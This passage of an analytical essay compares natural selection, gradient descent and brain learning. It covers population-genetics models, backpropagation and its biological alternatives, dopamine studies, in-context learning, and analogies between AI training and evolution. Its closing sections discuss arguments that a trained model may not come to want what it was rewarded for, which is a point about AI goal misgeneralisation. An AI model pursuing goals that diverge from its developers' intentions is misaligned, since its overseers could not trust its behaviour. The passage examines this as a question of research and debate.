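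Frank describes the law as a way of dividing any change into parts, not as a hypothesis that an observation could refute. That two processes both fit it is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Even a bank balance fits if interest counts as force and rent as bias. The flexible alignment maps that fitted any algorithm to any neural network had a similar fault. The law is more useful as a checklist for comparing two methods. It shows, for example, that selection and plain gradient descent differ in M even when they have the same f.

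### Grimmer's lineages

The philosopher Daniel Grimmer (2026) makes a version of this complaint in *Direct From Darwin*. He calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative", meaning that it sorts the parts of a method into categories but doesn't show which evolutionary process, if any, would carry the method out. His main example is the noise term, because Frank adds it to complete the formula instead of deriving it from how populations change by chance.

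Grimmer starts from a population and derives the learning methods from it. His organisms have genomes made of continuous numbers and reproduce asexually. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, and an organism's fitness doesn't depend on which others are present. If the population is large, it changes predictably because chance events average out. Grimmer then mathematically divides it into many small groups and follows the descendants of one group, which he calls a *lineage*. If the group is small enough, its average genome moves by the group's variance times the gradient of log fitness, so the variance acts as the step size.

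Mutation increases the variance in every generation, and the formula stops working when the group has spread too far. Suppose a lineage has a variance of 0.05 in each direction and mutation adds 0.01. To bring the total of 0.06 back to 0.05, the modeller divides the lineage into parts that each have a variance of 0.05 and picks one at random. The parts have different averages, and since the variance within the parts and the variance between them have to add up to 0.06, the averages have a variance of 0.01. Picking a part at random therefore shifts the average genome by a random amount. This gives the rule

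variance of the noise = variance added by mutation − change in the step size

To reduce the step size from 0.05 to 0.04, the modeller must use noise with a variance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The step size can grow by at most 0.01 per generation, because the noise can't have a negative variance. Engineers who train neural networks don't have this restriction.

With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent becomes an exact enough simulation of a lineage, and so do versions of Newton's method and of natural gradient descent. Adam, probably the most widely used method for training neural networks, does not become one. Its momentum keeps it moving for a while after the slope has become zero, but a population whose members are all equally fit moves only by chance. Grimmer changes Adam so that past movement only strengthens the response to a present slope. In his test on a standard problem, a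 narrow, curved ridge, both versions of Adam climbed the ridge, whereas a simpler method with the same step size in every direction mostly wandered at random.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic had earlier reached a narrower result in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023). They turned a model from population genetics into a class of algorithms and showed that these match stochastic gradient descent in a limiting case. Grimmer approves of their use of real genetics but objects that their method covers only steps of the same size in every direction.

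Grimmer's own result proves less than its name suggests, because it concerns one lineage, which the modeller chooses by dividing the population in a convenient way. The population as a whole moves differently, and to recover its movement one has to follow many lineages and give more weight to those that leave more descendants. Grimmer also points out that if the modeller follows a single individual in every generation, the variance is always zero, so selection never acts within the lineage and it changes only at random. This too is a faithful simulation. The same population can therefore contain lineages that look like stochastic gradient descent, like Newton's method and like a random walk. So his result shows that these methods are compatible with evolution, but not that evolution is one of them.

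The equivalence also assumes asexual reproduction, in which an organism passes on its whole genome with a few mutations, so a good combination of genes stays together. Sexual reproduction breaks up such combinations in every generation, so the equivalence describes many bacteria better than it describes birds or people.

### A parent and a mutated copy

A much simpler model shows where the gradient comes from. An organism with genome x makes an exact copy of itself and a copy with a small mutation, x + δ. One of the two becomes the next parent. A function f gives each genome a score, and the mutant's chance of winning rises with the difference between the scores. For a tiny mutation, the difference is δ·∇f, the mutation in each gene times the slope for that gene, added up. If the chance responds smoothly to the difference, it is ½ + k(δ·∇f) for some positive number k. The average step is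 then

E(δ × (½ + k(δ·∇f))) = ½E(δ) + kE(δ(δ·∇f)) = kσ²∇f

The term ½E(δ) is zero because opposite mutations are equally likely, and σ² is the variance of the mutations in each gene. So the average step is a small multiple of the gradient.

Suppose there are two genes, the slopes are (1, 0), k is ¼, and each mutation raises or lowers one gene by 0.1. A mutant with 0.1 more of the first gene wins 52.5 per cent of the time and one with 0.1 less wins 47.5 per cent. Mutants that differ in the second gene win half the time. The average change over the four mutations is (0.1 × 0.525 − 0.1 × 0.475)/4 = 0.00125 in the first gene and zero in the second.

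The argument needs six assumptions:

- The scores don't change over time or depend on other organisms.
- The genome is a fixed number of continuous quantities.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are infinitesimally small.
- The population contains only the parent or its two offspring.
- Organisms don't exchange or recombine genes.

None of these assumptions is true of animals. DNA consists of separate letters, and genomes gain and lose whole stretches of it. But some matter less than others. If certain mutations are more likely than others, a table of variances and covariances replaces σ², and the average step is still uphill, as in Lande's equation, but no longer along the gradient. If mutations are small but not infinitesimal, the result holds approximately.

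The argument for a single parent also applies to a large population if mutations are so rare that each spreads to every member or dies out before the next arises. If many mutations are present at once, the argument works only if organisms mix their genes thoroughly, so that each mutation spreads or dies out independently of the others. The population must also never split into species, and a mutation's advantage still can't depend on how common it is.

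### How close the match is

The most serious of the four objections to calling the parent-and-copy model "stochastic gradient descent" is that its noise has a different pattern. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from using a random batch of examples instead of all the data. In the parent-and-copy model, it comes from random mutations and from luck in the competition.

For example, a network with two parameters, p and q, predicts p + q for every example. The right answer is 1 for half the examples and −1 for the rest, and the error is half the squared difference between prediction and answer. At p = q = 0, the error's slope, averaged over all examples, is zero for both parameters. But a batch of four with the answers 1, 1, 1 and −1 has an average slope of −0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 both parameters rise by 0.05. Any batch changes p and q by the same amount because they enter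 the prediction in the same way, so p − q never changes.

In the parent-and-copy model, a mutation that raises p and lowers q is as likely as one that raises both. The true slope is zero, so both kinds of mutant win about half the time, and p − q drifts. With mutations of a realistic size, selection opposes changes in p + q because they make the predictions worse, while changes in p − q have no effect on the predictions and can accumulate. Most of the drift is then in the one direction in which stochastic gradient descent has no noise, so evolutionary drift under weak selection is a misleading guide to how this network drifts in training.

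A defender of the match can reply that fitness in nature is also an average over samples. Suppose that p + q is the size of a plant, that large plants do better in wet years and small ones in dry years, and that both kinds of year are equally common. A wet year acts like a batch with too many 1s. If the plants vary equally and independently in p and q, it favours an increase in both. Grimmer's model includes this kind of variation, since each generation can face a different environment. Selection would then have correlated noise like that in stochastic gradient descent, but drift would remain a difference, because stochastic gradient descent lacks it unless an engineer adds it.

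The step size is also different. In plain gradient descent, a slope twice as steep gives a step twice as long. In the parent-and-copy model, this depends on how the competition works. If the fitter organism always wins, however small its advantage, the average step is the same length on a gentle slope as on a steep one. Large steps also affect the two processes differently, because gradient descent uses only the slope where a step starts, while selection acts on the result of the step. With the error (*w* − 3)² and a step size of 1.1, gradient descent moves *w* from 5 to 0.6 and raises the error from 4 to 5.76. A mutant that made the same jump would usually lose to its unmutated sibling.

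Whether a difference in step size matters depends on the finding. The defender argues that engineers alter the step size all the time, with momentum, schedules and methods such as Adam, and that nobody thinks this makes their methods unlike gradient descent in any important way. But Adam often trains networks much faster than plain stochastic gradient descent, and the two can arrive at different solutions. These differences matter to someone predicting how long training will take, but not to someone who only wants to know whether it tends to reduce error.

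The word "fitness" is another difficulty. Biologists usually use it to mean the expected number of offspring, or the expected change in a type's share of the population. In the parent-and-copy model, f is only a score that affects which organism survives, and exactly one survives each round whatever the scores are. Calling f "fitness" is reasonable in an older sense, since Darwin used the word to mean being well fitted to the environment, but a result about f isn't yet a result about numbers of offspring. Lande's equation doesn't have this problem, because its W̄ is an average of numbers that biologists can count.

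Finally, critics can say that the model's conclusion was nearly inevitable. Its mutations are equally likely in every direction and too small for curvature to matter, so only the slope of f can give the average step a direction. By this standard, almost any method of improvement that compares nearby points counts as gradient descent, and only methods that use curvature, such as Newton's, are excluded. An equivalence this broad doesn't show how any two of the methods it covers differ.

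I think both sides are partly right.

Natural selection and gradient descent do match, but only at a coarse level of description, just as two tills match when both are described as adding up prices. The match is useful for carrying a finding from one process to the other if that finding depends only on the direction of the average step.

### Which findings carry over

Some findings depend only on that direction. If fitness is fixed and changes are small, neither process will on average accept a change that is harmful now for the sake of a later benefit. A biologist who knows this about selection can expect the same of plain gradient descent. Momentum weakens this expectation because it can carry a network through a stretch where its loss rises, and noise can have a similar effect in both processes.

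The speed of evolution is a poor guide to the speed of training. In the parent-and-copy model, a mutation of a given length is spread over all the genes, so the average step shrinks as the number of genes grows. With a million genes it is 500,000 times smaller than with two. Gradient descent calculates the slopes for a million parameters together, with little more computation than running the network a few times. Real populations make up some of the difference by testing many mutants at once. But strong selection uses up the variation it acts on, and mutation can take a long time to restore it, as Frank notes, whereas gradient descent doesn't use up its step size.

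Recombination also affects how fast a population adapts. If one bird has a mutation for a longer beak and another has one for better eyesight, a descendant of both can inherit both mutations. In an asexual population the two lineages compete, and one mutation is usually lost unless it arises again in the winning lineage. An ordinary training run has only one list of parameters, so it has nothing to recombine, and findings about the benefits of sex mostly don't apply to it.

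Because gradient descent adjusts a single list of parameters, it also cannot produce anything like speciation. Suppose that birds with beaks of 8 mm and 12 mm can each eat a common kind of seed, while 10 mm suits neither. A population that starts with an average of 10 mm may split into two groups. The average stays at 10 mm, as Lande's equation predicts, although soon hardly any bird has a beak of that size. A network midway between two good solutions can only move towards one of them.

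Natural selection differs most from gradient descent when fitness changes, because then even the average step can lower mean fitness instead of raising it. Let p be the share of cooperators in a population. Cooperators leave 1 + 2p offspring each and cheats leave 2 + 2p, so everyone benefits from cooperators but cheats always do better. Mean fitness, the average number of offspring, is 2 + p. If half the population cooperates, cooperators leave 2 offspring and cheats leave 3, so mean fitness is 2.5. In the next generation only 40 per cent cooperate, and mean fitness falls to 2.4.

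The Price equation still gives the right change in the share of cooperators. Lande's derivation fails at its third step, which assumes that an individual's fitness stays the same when the population's average shifts. Gradient descent on a fixed set of examples doesn't have this problem, since a small enough step down the true gradient always reduces the error. But engineers sometimes train a program to play a game against copies of itself, and then each improvement makes its opponents better too. Findings about cheats and cooperators may be a better guide to that kind of training than results derived from Lande's equation.

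## Whether human learning and gradient descent are the same process

Human learning resembles gradient descent more closely than natural selection does, because human learning and gradient descent both adjust the connections in one network, while natural selection changes the make-up of a population. Many researchers describe both learning and gradient descent as ways of reducing *prediction error*, the difference between what a system predicts and what happens. Whether they match in more detail depends largely on how the brain determines which connections to change. Much of the evidence comes from monkeys, rats and mice, so applying it to people also involves transporting findings from one system to another.

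### What reducing prediction error excludes

If food always follows a light, a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. If experimenters then add a sound to the light and keep giving the food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, although sound and food now occur together many times. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) cites this effect, called *blocking*, as evidence that prediction errors drive learning. If the rat's brain strengthened every link between things that occur together, the rat would have learned about the sound.

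Gradient descent also produces blocking. Suppose a network predicts food by adding the weights of the cues that are present, and training has raised the light's weight to 1 while the sound's is still 0. When both cues are present, the network predicts 1, the food arrives, and the error is zero, so neither weight changes.

The claim excludes much less if any measure of performance can count as the error and a rule only has to reduce it somehow. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that a wide class of rules that improve such a measure, if their steps are small, amount to natural gradient descent with a suitable measure of distance. Suppose the error falls fastest if a network raises parameter *p* and leaves *q* alone, so the steepest direction is (1, 0), but the learning rule raises *p* by 1 and *q* by 3. The table of numbers

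| | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 10 | −3 |
| *q* | −3 | 1 |

turns the step (1, 3) into (10 − 9, −3 + 3), or (1, 0). Natural gradient descent that measures distance with this table would take exactly the step (1, 3). Such a table exists whenever a step points at least slightly downhill. The error can even rise for a while, because the proof then applies to its average over a longer period.

So, in this loose sense, the claim that brains do gradient descent rules out little except learning that fails to improve anything. Shoji and colleagues also give a more informative number, which measures how far the table has to distort distances. It is 1 for plain gradient descent and at least about 38 for the step above. Calculating it for a brain would require a record of how all the relevant connections changed and a known measure of error, and neuroscientists have neither.

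### How backpropagation works

Gradient descent requires the slope of the error for every connection, including those far from the output. *Backpropagation* is the standard way to calculate these slopes. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates backpropagation with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon.

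We can put numbers to the example. The sight of the river has the value 1 and reaches a hidden unit through connection *a*. The hidden unit leads to a sound unit through connection *b* and to a smell unit through connection *c*. All three connections have strength 1, so the network predicts 1 for both sound and smell. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has injured its ear. Backpropagation then works as follows:

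1. Subtract the outcome from each prediction. The error is 1 − 0 = 1 for sound and 1 − 1 = 0 for smell.
2. Multiply each error by the hidden unit's activity, which is 1. This gives a slope of 1 for *b* and 0 for *c*.
3. Pass the errors back to the hidden unit, multiplying each by the connection it passes, and add them up: 1 × *b* + 0 × *c* = 1.
4. Multiply the result by the activity of the river unit. This gives a slope of 1 for *a*.

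In a deeper network, the last two steps repeat layer by layer, so a single backward pass gives the slope for every connection. With a step size of 0.2, *a* and *b* fall to 0.8 and *c* stays at 1. When the bear next sees the river, the network predicts 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for sound, which is better, but 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for smell, which is worse. The network has partly unlearned the smell of salmon because both predictions depend on *a*.

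### Why a brain can't copy it exactly

Neuroscientists see little difficulty in a brain multiplying an error by a cell's activity, since both could be available at the connection between two cells. They find it harder to explain how a brain could pass errors back through layers of cells. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* lists several ways backpropagation differs from what researchers know about brains, and most concern this backward pass.

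- *Separate backward signals.* Nerve fibres mostly carry signals one way, so errors would need a path of their own. In backpropagation these signals change the connections without affecting the units' activity, whereas feedback in the brain does affect what cells do.
- *Matching weights.* The backward path has to multiply by the same *b* and *c* as the forward path. If they are different connections, something has to keep them equal.
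- *Non-local information.* The change in *a* depends on *b*, *c* and the errors at the output, none of which is present where *a* is. It also depends on how steeply each unit responds to its input, and each layer has to wait for the errors from the layers after it.

Some of these requirements are less strict than they look. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced the matching weights with fixed random ones, and their networks still learned. In the bear's network, a random weight of 0.5 in place of *b* would halve the change in *a* without altering its direction. A negative weight would change *a* in the wrong direction at first, but the forward connections tend to adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. When Shoji and colleagues trained a small network this way to recognise handwritten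 digits, its error sometimes rose from one step to the next but fell on average.

In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues proposed that feedback slightly changes the activity of the cells it reaches, and that this change can serve as the error signal, so feedback does not need a separate path. For example, if feedback lowers the hidden unit's activity from 1 to 0.9, *a* can weaken in proportion to the difference of 0.1, which is available locally.

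*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the cortex in which cells in the upper layers carry errors and cells in a deeper layer carry representations. The two groups don't have to pair up one to one, and connections between areas follow measurements of the macaque visual cortex. The model learns continuously, without separate forward and backward phases. Max and colleagues report that it learns about as well as ordinary artificial networks and still works with many areas, while models that compute errors in the branches of a single type of cell fail beyond two areas.

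Max and colleagues argue that if the cortex has error cells, it should use them as fully as backpropagation does. Researchers have recorded responses in people, monkeys, mice and birds to mismatches between expected and actual events. But these recordings show only that brains register errors, which other learning rules also need.

### Changing activity before connections

Song and colleagues think neuroscientists should stop looking for approximations to backpropagation. In their alternative, *prospective configuration*, the network's activity first settles into a pattern that fits the outcome, and the connections then change to support that pattern. In backpropagation, the connections change first, and the activity changes as a result.

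They picture the process as a machine with springs. In the bear's network, one spring pulls the hidden unit towards 1, the value the river predicts. A second pulls it towards 0, the value that fits the silence, and a third pulls it towards 1, the value that fits the salmon. The unit settles at the average, 2/3. Then *a* and *b* weaken because they predicted too much, while *c* gets stronger because a hidden unit at 2/3 would predict too little salmon. The table compares the two rules, with a step size of 0.5 for prospective configuration so that both correct the sound by about the same amount.

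| Prediction on next seeing the river | Before | After backpropagation | After prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound of water | 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Smell of salmon | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

In simulations, prospective configuration interfered less than backpropagation with what a network had already learned, and its advantage grew with the number of layers. It did particularly well when the network had to learn from one example at a time, as animals do, or when the meaning of its outputs kept changing.

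They also simulated earlier experiments on people. In one, participants moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later the red background appeared with the push that had gone with blue. In the simulated network, backpropagation then changes nothing that concerns blue, because the blue background wasn't there. Under prospective configuration, the familiar push activates the unit for the blue situation, so the network learns about blue as well. The participants did change how they compensated on the next blue trial, as prospective configuration predicts, and by more than they did after a blue trial with the wrong push.

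In another experiment, people chose between two options, one of which paid out more often, and the options occasionally swapped payout rates. When people switched after an unrewarded choice, brain scans showed a higher expected reward, as if failure with one option had raised their estimate of the other. A network with one hidden unit representing which option was better reproduced this result when trained with prospective configuration but not when trained with backpropagation.

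These simulations support the theory less strongly than new experiments would, because Song and colleagues chose experiments with known results, which statistical models of how people infer hidden situations had already explained. Most of the networks were tiny and built to reflect the task, though larger ones gave the same result for the stick. In the comparison, the network trained with backpropagation also receives only the background colour as input. If it could remember the last push too, long training with backpropagation might teach it to infer the situation from that push. So the results are evidence against backpropagation as the rule that changes connections from one trial to the next, but weaker evidence against it as the rule that shaped the network over years. Prospective configuration also has the problem of matching weights. The networks start with equal forward and backward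 connections, which then stay equal, and Song and colleagues suggest that this equality could develop if connections gradually decay.

They call their principle "fundamentally different" from backpropagation, whereas Max and colleagues regard the two as closely related. Both descriptions are defensible. Once the bear's network has settled, its hidden unit has moved by −1/3, the sum of the errors passed back through *b* and *c* (−2/3 and 1/3), so errors travel back just as they do in backpropagation. But the activity is different, so the connections change differently too. If the connections change before the activity has had time to move far, the changes are the same as in backpropagation. The two rules therefore lie at opposite ends of a range, defined by how far the activity moves before the connections change. An engineer who finds that deep networks need errors specific to each unit can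 expect this to hold for both rules, but she can't assume that a brain forgets the salmon as fast as her network does.

### Dopamine and a reopened match

Dopamine, which seemed a closer match to gradient descent, sends roughly the same learning signal to many cells at once, whereas backpropagation gives each unit its own error.

Schultz and colleagues described recordings from dopamine cells in monkeys that learned to touch a lever for fruit juice after a light came on. Early in training, the cells fired when the juice arrived. After several days, they fired at the light instead. If the juice didn't come, the cells fired below their usual rate at the moment it was due.

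This pattern fits the *temporal-difference error*, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced in the early 1980s:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r is the reward, V is the prediction of future reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and the juice is worth 1. Before training, V is 0, so the juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light raises V from 0 to 1, which gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the light. The juice then gives an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Data on animal learning had partly inspired the method, so some resemblance was expected, but nobody had built it to fit dopamine.

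For about 25 years, the match between dopamine and the temporal-difference error was the best-known case of a learning algorithm that appeared to match a brain. Then Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that animals learn by looking back from an important event, such as a reward, to check whether a cue came before it more often than chance would predict. On this view, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The older results fit both accounts equally well because the experiments had not covered situations in which the two disagree. Jeong and colleagues tested those situations by measuring dopamine in mice.

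| Situation | Prediction-error account | Looking-back account | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice new to sugar water get drops at random times | Response to drops shrinks slightly | Response grows | It grew |
| The wait since the last drop was long | Weaker response | Stronger response | Stronger |
| The delay between cue and sugar goes from 3 to 9 seconds for good | Response to cue falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
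| The cue comes without sugar until mice stop licking | Response to cue falls to zero | Response persists | It persisted |
| A second cue comes before the first cue's sugar | Response is negative | Response is weaker but positive | Weaker but positive |

The results are hard for the standard theory to explain, but some of them conflict with it only under assumptions added to the formula. The prediction about the second cue, for example, assumes that the animal treats every cue as the start of a new trial. Schultz and colleagues had admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain represents a cue over time, so a defender can change the assumption about cues and keep the prediction error, though this makes the theory harder to refute.

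Other laboratories have kept the prediction-error account but widened it. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues that had no connection with reward. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers artificially stimulated rats' dopamine cells in three experiments. The rats learned to link the cues that came before the stimulation to the events that followed them, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves, as the simplest theory implies they should.

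*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the laboratory behind the looking-back theory, reports a result that is hard to reconcile with ordinary training by gradient descent. Thirsty mice were taught that a tone came before sugar water. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn this, and mice that waited ten minutes needed 8.8. Both groups therefore learned after about an hour and a half of training, and the extra trials did not help the first group. Intervals of 30 and 300 seconds gave a similar ratio, 176 trials to 16.7, and learning about electric shocks scaled the same way.

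In an artificial network, removing nine in ten examples removes nine tenths of the training steps, and the time between steps has no effect. An engineer could imitate the mice by making the step size proportional to the time since the last reward. Temporal-difference models allow this scaling because they don't specify the step size, but they don't explain it. Burke and colleagues explain it with a model based on the looking-back theory, in which rewards trigger the learning. Whichever theory is right, the number of examples an ordinary network needs is a poor guide to the number a mouse needs.

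### Learning from a prompt

Language models can also learn without changing any parameters. If a prompt contains a few examples of a task, the model often completes the next one correctly. Some researchers have suggested that the model runs gradient descent internally while it reads.

For a simple rule, a transformer's attention step can make the same prediction as a step of gradient descent. Suppose a prompt contains the input-answer pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict the answer for 3 using a rule of the form *w* times the input. Gradient descent that starts at *w* = 0 with a step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1 and so predicts 3. Attention can get the same number by multiplying each example's answer by the product of its input and 3, then adding the results and scaling by the step size, which gives 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3. A second step of gradient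 descent moves *w* to 1.5 and a third to 1.75, each closer to the right value of 2.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues made this case in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), using transformers trained on problems of this kind. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of this work, reports related results by Akyürek and colleagues, whose transformers imitated gradient descent and ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best single-layer transformer for such problems takes one step of gradient descent with rescaled directions, and that stacked layers can each take one step. The match was found in small models trained for the purpose.

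*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Lingfeng Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared learning from the prompt with gradient descent on the same examples, using a large model trained on ordinary text. The two changed the model's outputs differently, and they differed in how much the order of the examples mattered. A gradient descent step that adds up all the examples gives the same result in any order. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found a weakness in some of the earlier evidence. Untrained models, which can't learn from a prompt, scored about as high on similarity to gradient descent as trained ones.

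Later work has mostly extended the theory or loosened the claim. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) argues that transformers may learn to classify by *kernel* gradient descent, which allows more flexible measures of how well an example matches the question. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that the effect of a prompt on part of a transformer is equivalent to a temporary change in its weights. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by 2, and the prompt adds 0.5 to the input. An input of 1 then gives 3, as if the weight were 3, but an input of 2 gives 5, as if the weight were 2.5. Gradient descent would leave the same new weight for both inputs. Almost any effect of context can be described as a weight change that varies with the input, so the equivalence doesn't show that the model is descending a gradient. The detailed claim remains unproven for large language models.

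### The amount of language

A child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses an estimate of 100 million words for what an English-speaking child receives by about age 12. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts the training data of current models at trillions of words, although it cites a 2022 paper for this. By these figures, the models receive at least ten thousand times as many words as the child.

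The gap in how many words children and language models need doesn't affect a functional description such as "learns to speak grammatical English", which doesn't mention the number of words. It does matter for any finding about the speed of learning. But it doesn't show that the learning rules differ, because the learners also start in different states. For example, gradient descent on the error (*w* − 3)² with a step size of 0.1 takes 14 steps to bring *w* from 5 to within 0.1 of 3, but only 4 steps from 3.2. A child's brain starts with whatever its genes laid down, and the child also sees, touches and talks to people. It is a separate question which part of AI training should count as the equivalent of that head start.

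The comparison is also uneven because a large model learns many languages and a great deal that no child knows. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, offers a fairer comparison by limiting competitors to 10 or 100 million words of training data. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) lists making language models more relevant to how people acquire language as one aim.

*Baby Scale* (2026) trains models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text did. Results also varied a good deal depending on which child's transcripts were used. The probabilities the models gave to individual words correlated with how well children learned those words. This is some reason to think that findings from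 the models about which words are easy to learn from what children hear also hold for children, though many learning rules could produce this correlation.

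## Which part of AI training corresponds to evolution and which to human learning

Comparing how many words a child and a language model need is fair only if training a model corresponds to growing up. Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that training is instead like the evolution of the human species, and that a model's reading of a prompt is like a human life. On this view, the trillions of words that a model reads in training correspond to what our ancestors experienced over billions of years. Natural selection stored some of that experience in our genes, so a newborn already benefits from it.

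The choice of pairing matters most to people who use human history to predict how AI systems will turn out, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book argues that creating superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. One of its arguments starts from the fact that people use contraception even though natural selection favoured those who left many descendants. Many critics accept this fact but deny that training an AI corresponds to natural selection.

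### Three pairings

Buckman starts from four differences between people and neural networks. People learn all their lives, whereas developers usually train a network first and then use it. People need far less text, they can pick up a skill from a handful of examples, and they don't suddenly lose one skill when they practise another, as networks often do. These differences shrink if training corresponds to evolution, which is slow, draws on enormous experience and can make a species lose an old ability, such as breathing under water. A model learns from its prompt quickly and from few examples, as a person does.

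He also mentions two facts that fit his pairing badly. Large language models have more parameters than human DNA has letters, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. He suggests that developers may pack more into the parameters than evolution packed into DNA.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a different pairing in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. In his example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the code that engineers write corresponds to the genome, training to learning within a lifetime, and the trained player to an adult. The engineers take the place of evolution. They still use something like evolution when they let a computer try many step sizes or numbers of layers,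 but by then they have done most of the design themselves.

Byrnes supports this with the history of engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't run an automated search over thousands of generations of wings. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms, rather than finding them by automated search. He thinks automated search suits programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few simple principles but may take weeks to run on a supercomputer.

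Other critics of Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to selective breeding. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and what surroundings they live in, much as developers choose which answers to reward and which texts a model reads.

| Part of AI development | Training as evolution | Training as learning in a lifetime | Training as breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers choose the design and the reward | No clear counterpart | Natural selection shapes the genome | Breeders choose the traits they want |
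| Gradient descent changes the parameters | Natural selection changes the genome | Experience changes the brain | Breeding changes the genome |
| The model responds to a prompt | A person lives and learns | An adult thinks and acts | An animal lives its life |

Each pairing matches some variables and misses others.

| Variable | AI training | Natural selection | One person's learning | Breeding |
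|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the process changes | The connections that produce behaviour | Genes, which affect how a brain grows and learns | The connections that produce behaviour | Genes |
| What fixes the reward | Developers' choices | Whatever affects reproduction | Mostly inherited brain circuits | Breeders' choices |
| Experience needed | Trillions of words | That of countless ancestors | About two decades | Many generations, starting from a capable animal |

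Training matches a person's learning in the first row, breeding in the second and natural selection, more or less, in the third.

Two factual disagreements lie behind the choice. One is about how much of an adult's mind genes determine. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked why people compare the two processes, since selection works on the brain's design and learning rules, while gradient descent is itself a learning rule. Byrnes answered that evolution had mostly designed a learning algorithm. He added that psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning a smaller role, and that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view. If genes determine much of what adults want, selection shaped those wants fairly directly, which makes it more like gradient descent.

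The other disagreement is about how much a model learns after training. Byrnes compares a trained model to a fully formed adult, while Buckman compares it to a newborn with a talent for learning. Byrnes conceded that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learns something as it reads, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. Developers now rely heavily on such learning, for example when they give a model a long document and a task that takes hours. Buckman's pairing is therefore more plausible now than when Byrnes wrote, though nobody has shown that learning from a prompt can do everything human learning does.

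### Selecting for something and wanting it

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* says that Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to warn that rewarding friendly answers won't necessarily produce a friendly AI. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but few people make it their main aim to leave as many as possible. A contributor to *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, an online discussion of the analogy, says the analogy was originally meant to show that selecting for success at something doesn't necessarily produce a creature that wants that thing.

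This inference requires very little similarity between evolution and AI training. The claim that selecting for a result always produces a desire for it covers every kind of selection, so one exception refutes it, just as the cube-root till refuted Marr's claim that his four conditions define addition.

An existence proof like this refutes a claim only if its example falls under that claim. An optimist can instead claim only that a model will come to want what developers reward if they score its answers one by one and adjust its parameters directly. Human evolution is not a counterexample to this narrower claim, because nobody scored our ancestors' thoughts.

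Human learning provides a closer example. Suppose a button would stimulate a person's reward system as strongly as possible but kill someone he loves. Most people wouldn't press it, so years of learning from reward haven't made reward their goal. The optimist could narrow the claim again, to artificial networks only, so that only an artificial network could be a counterexample. Each time the optimist narrows the claim, fewer analogies count against it, but there is also less general evidence for it.

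The first inference still holds when the pairing changes, so even critics of the analogy can accept it. Byrnes rejects evolution as a model of how people will build AGI, but in the discussion that CuriousApe11 started he calls it a perfectly fine example of the obvious point that a model trained with a certain reward won't necessarily aim to maximise that reward, or even know what it is. Selective breeding supports the same point, since a farmer who breeds cows for milk gets cows that give a lot of milk without wanting to.

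This shows only that a mismatch is possible, not how often mismatches occur or how bad they are. The optimist may have meant only that they are rare or small.

### How far the goals diverge

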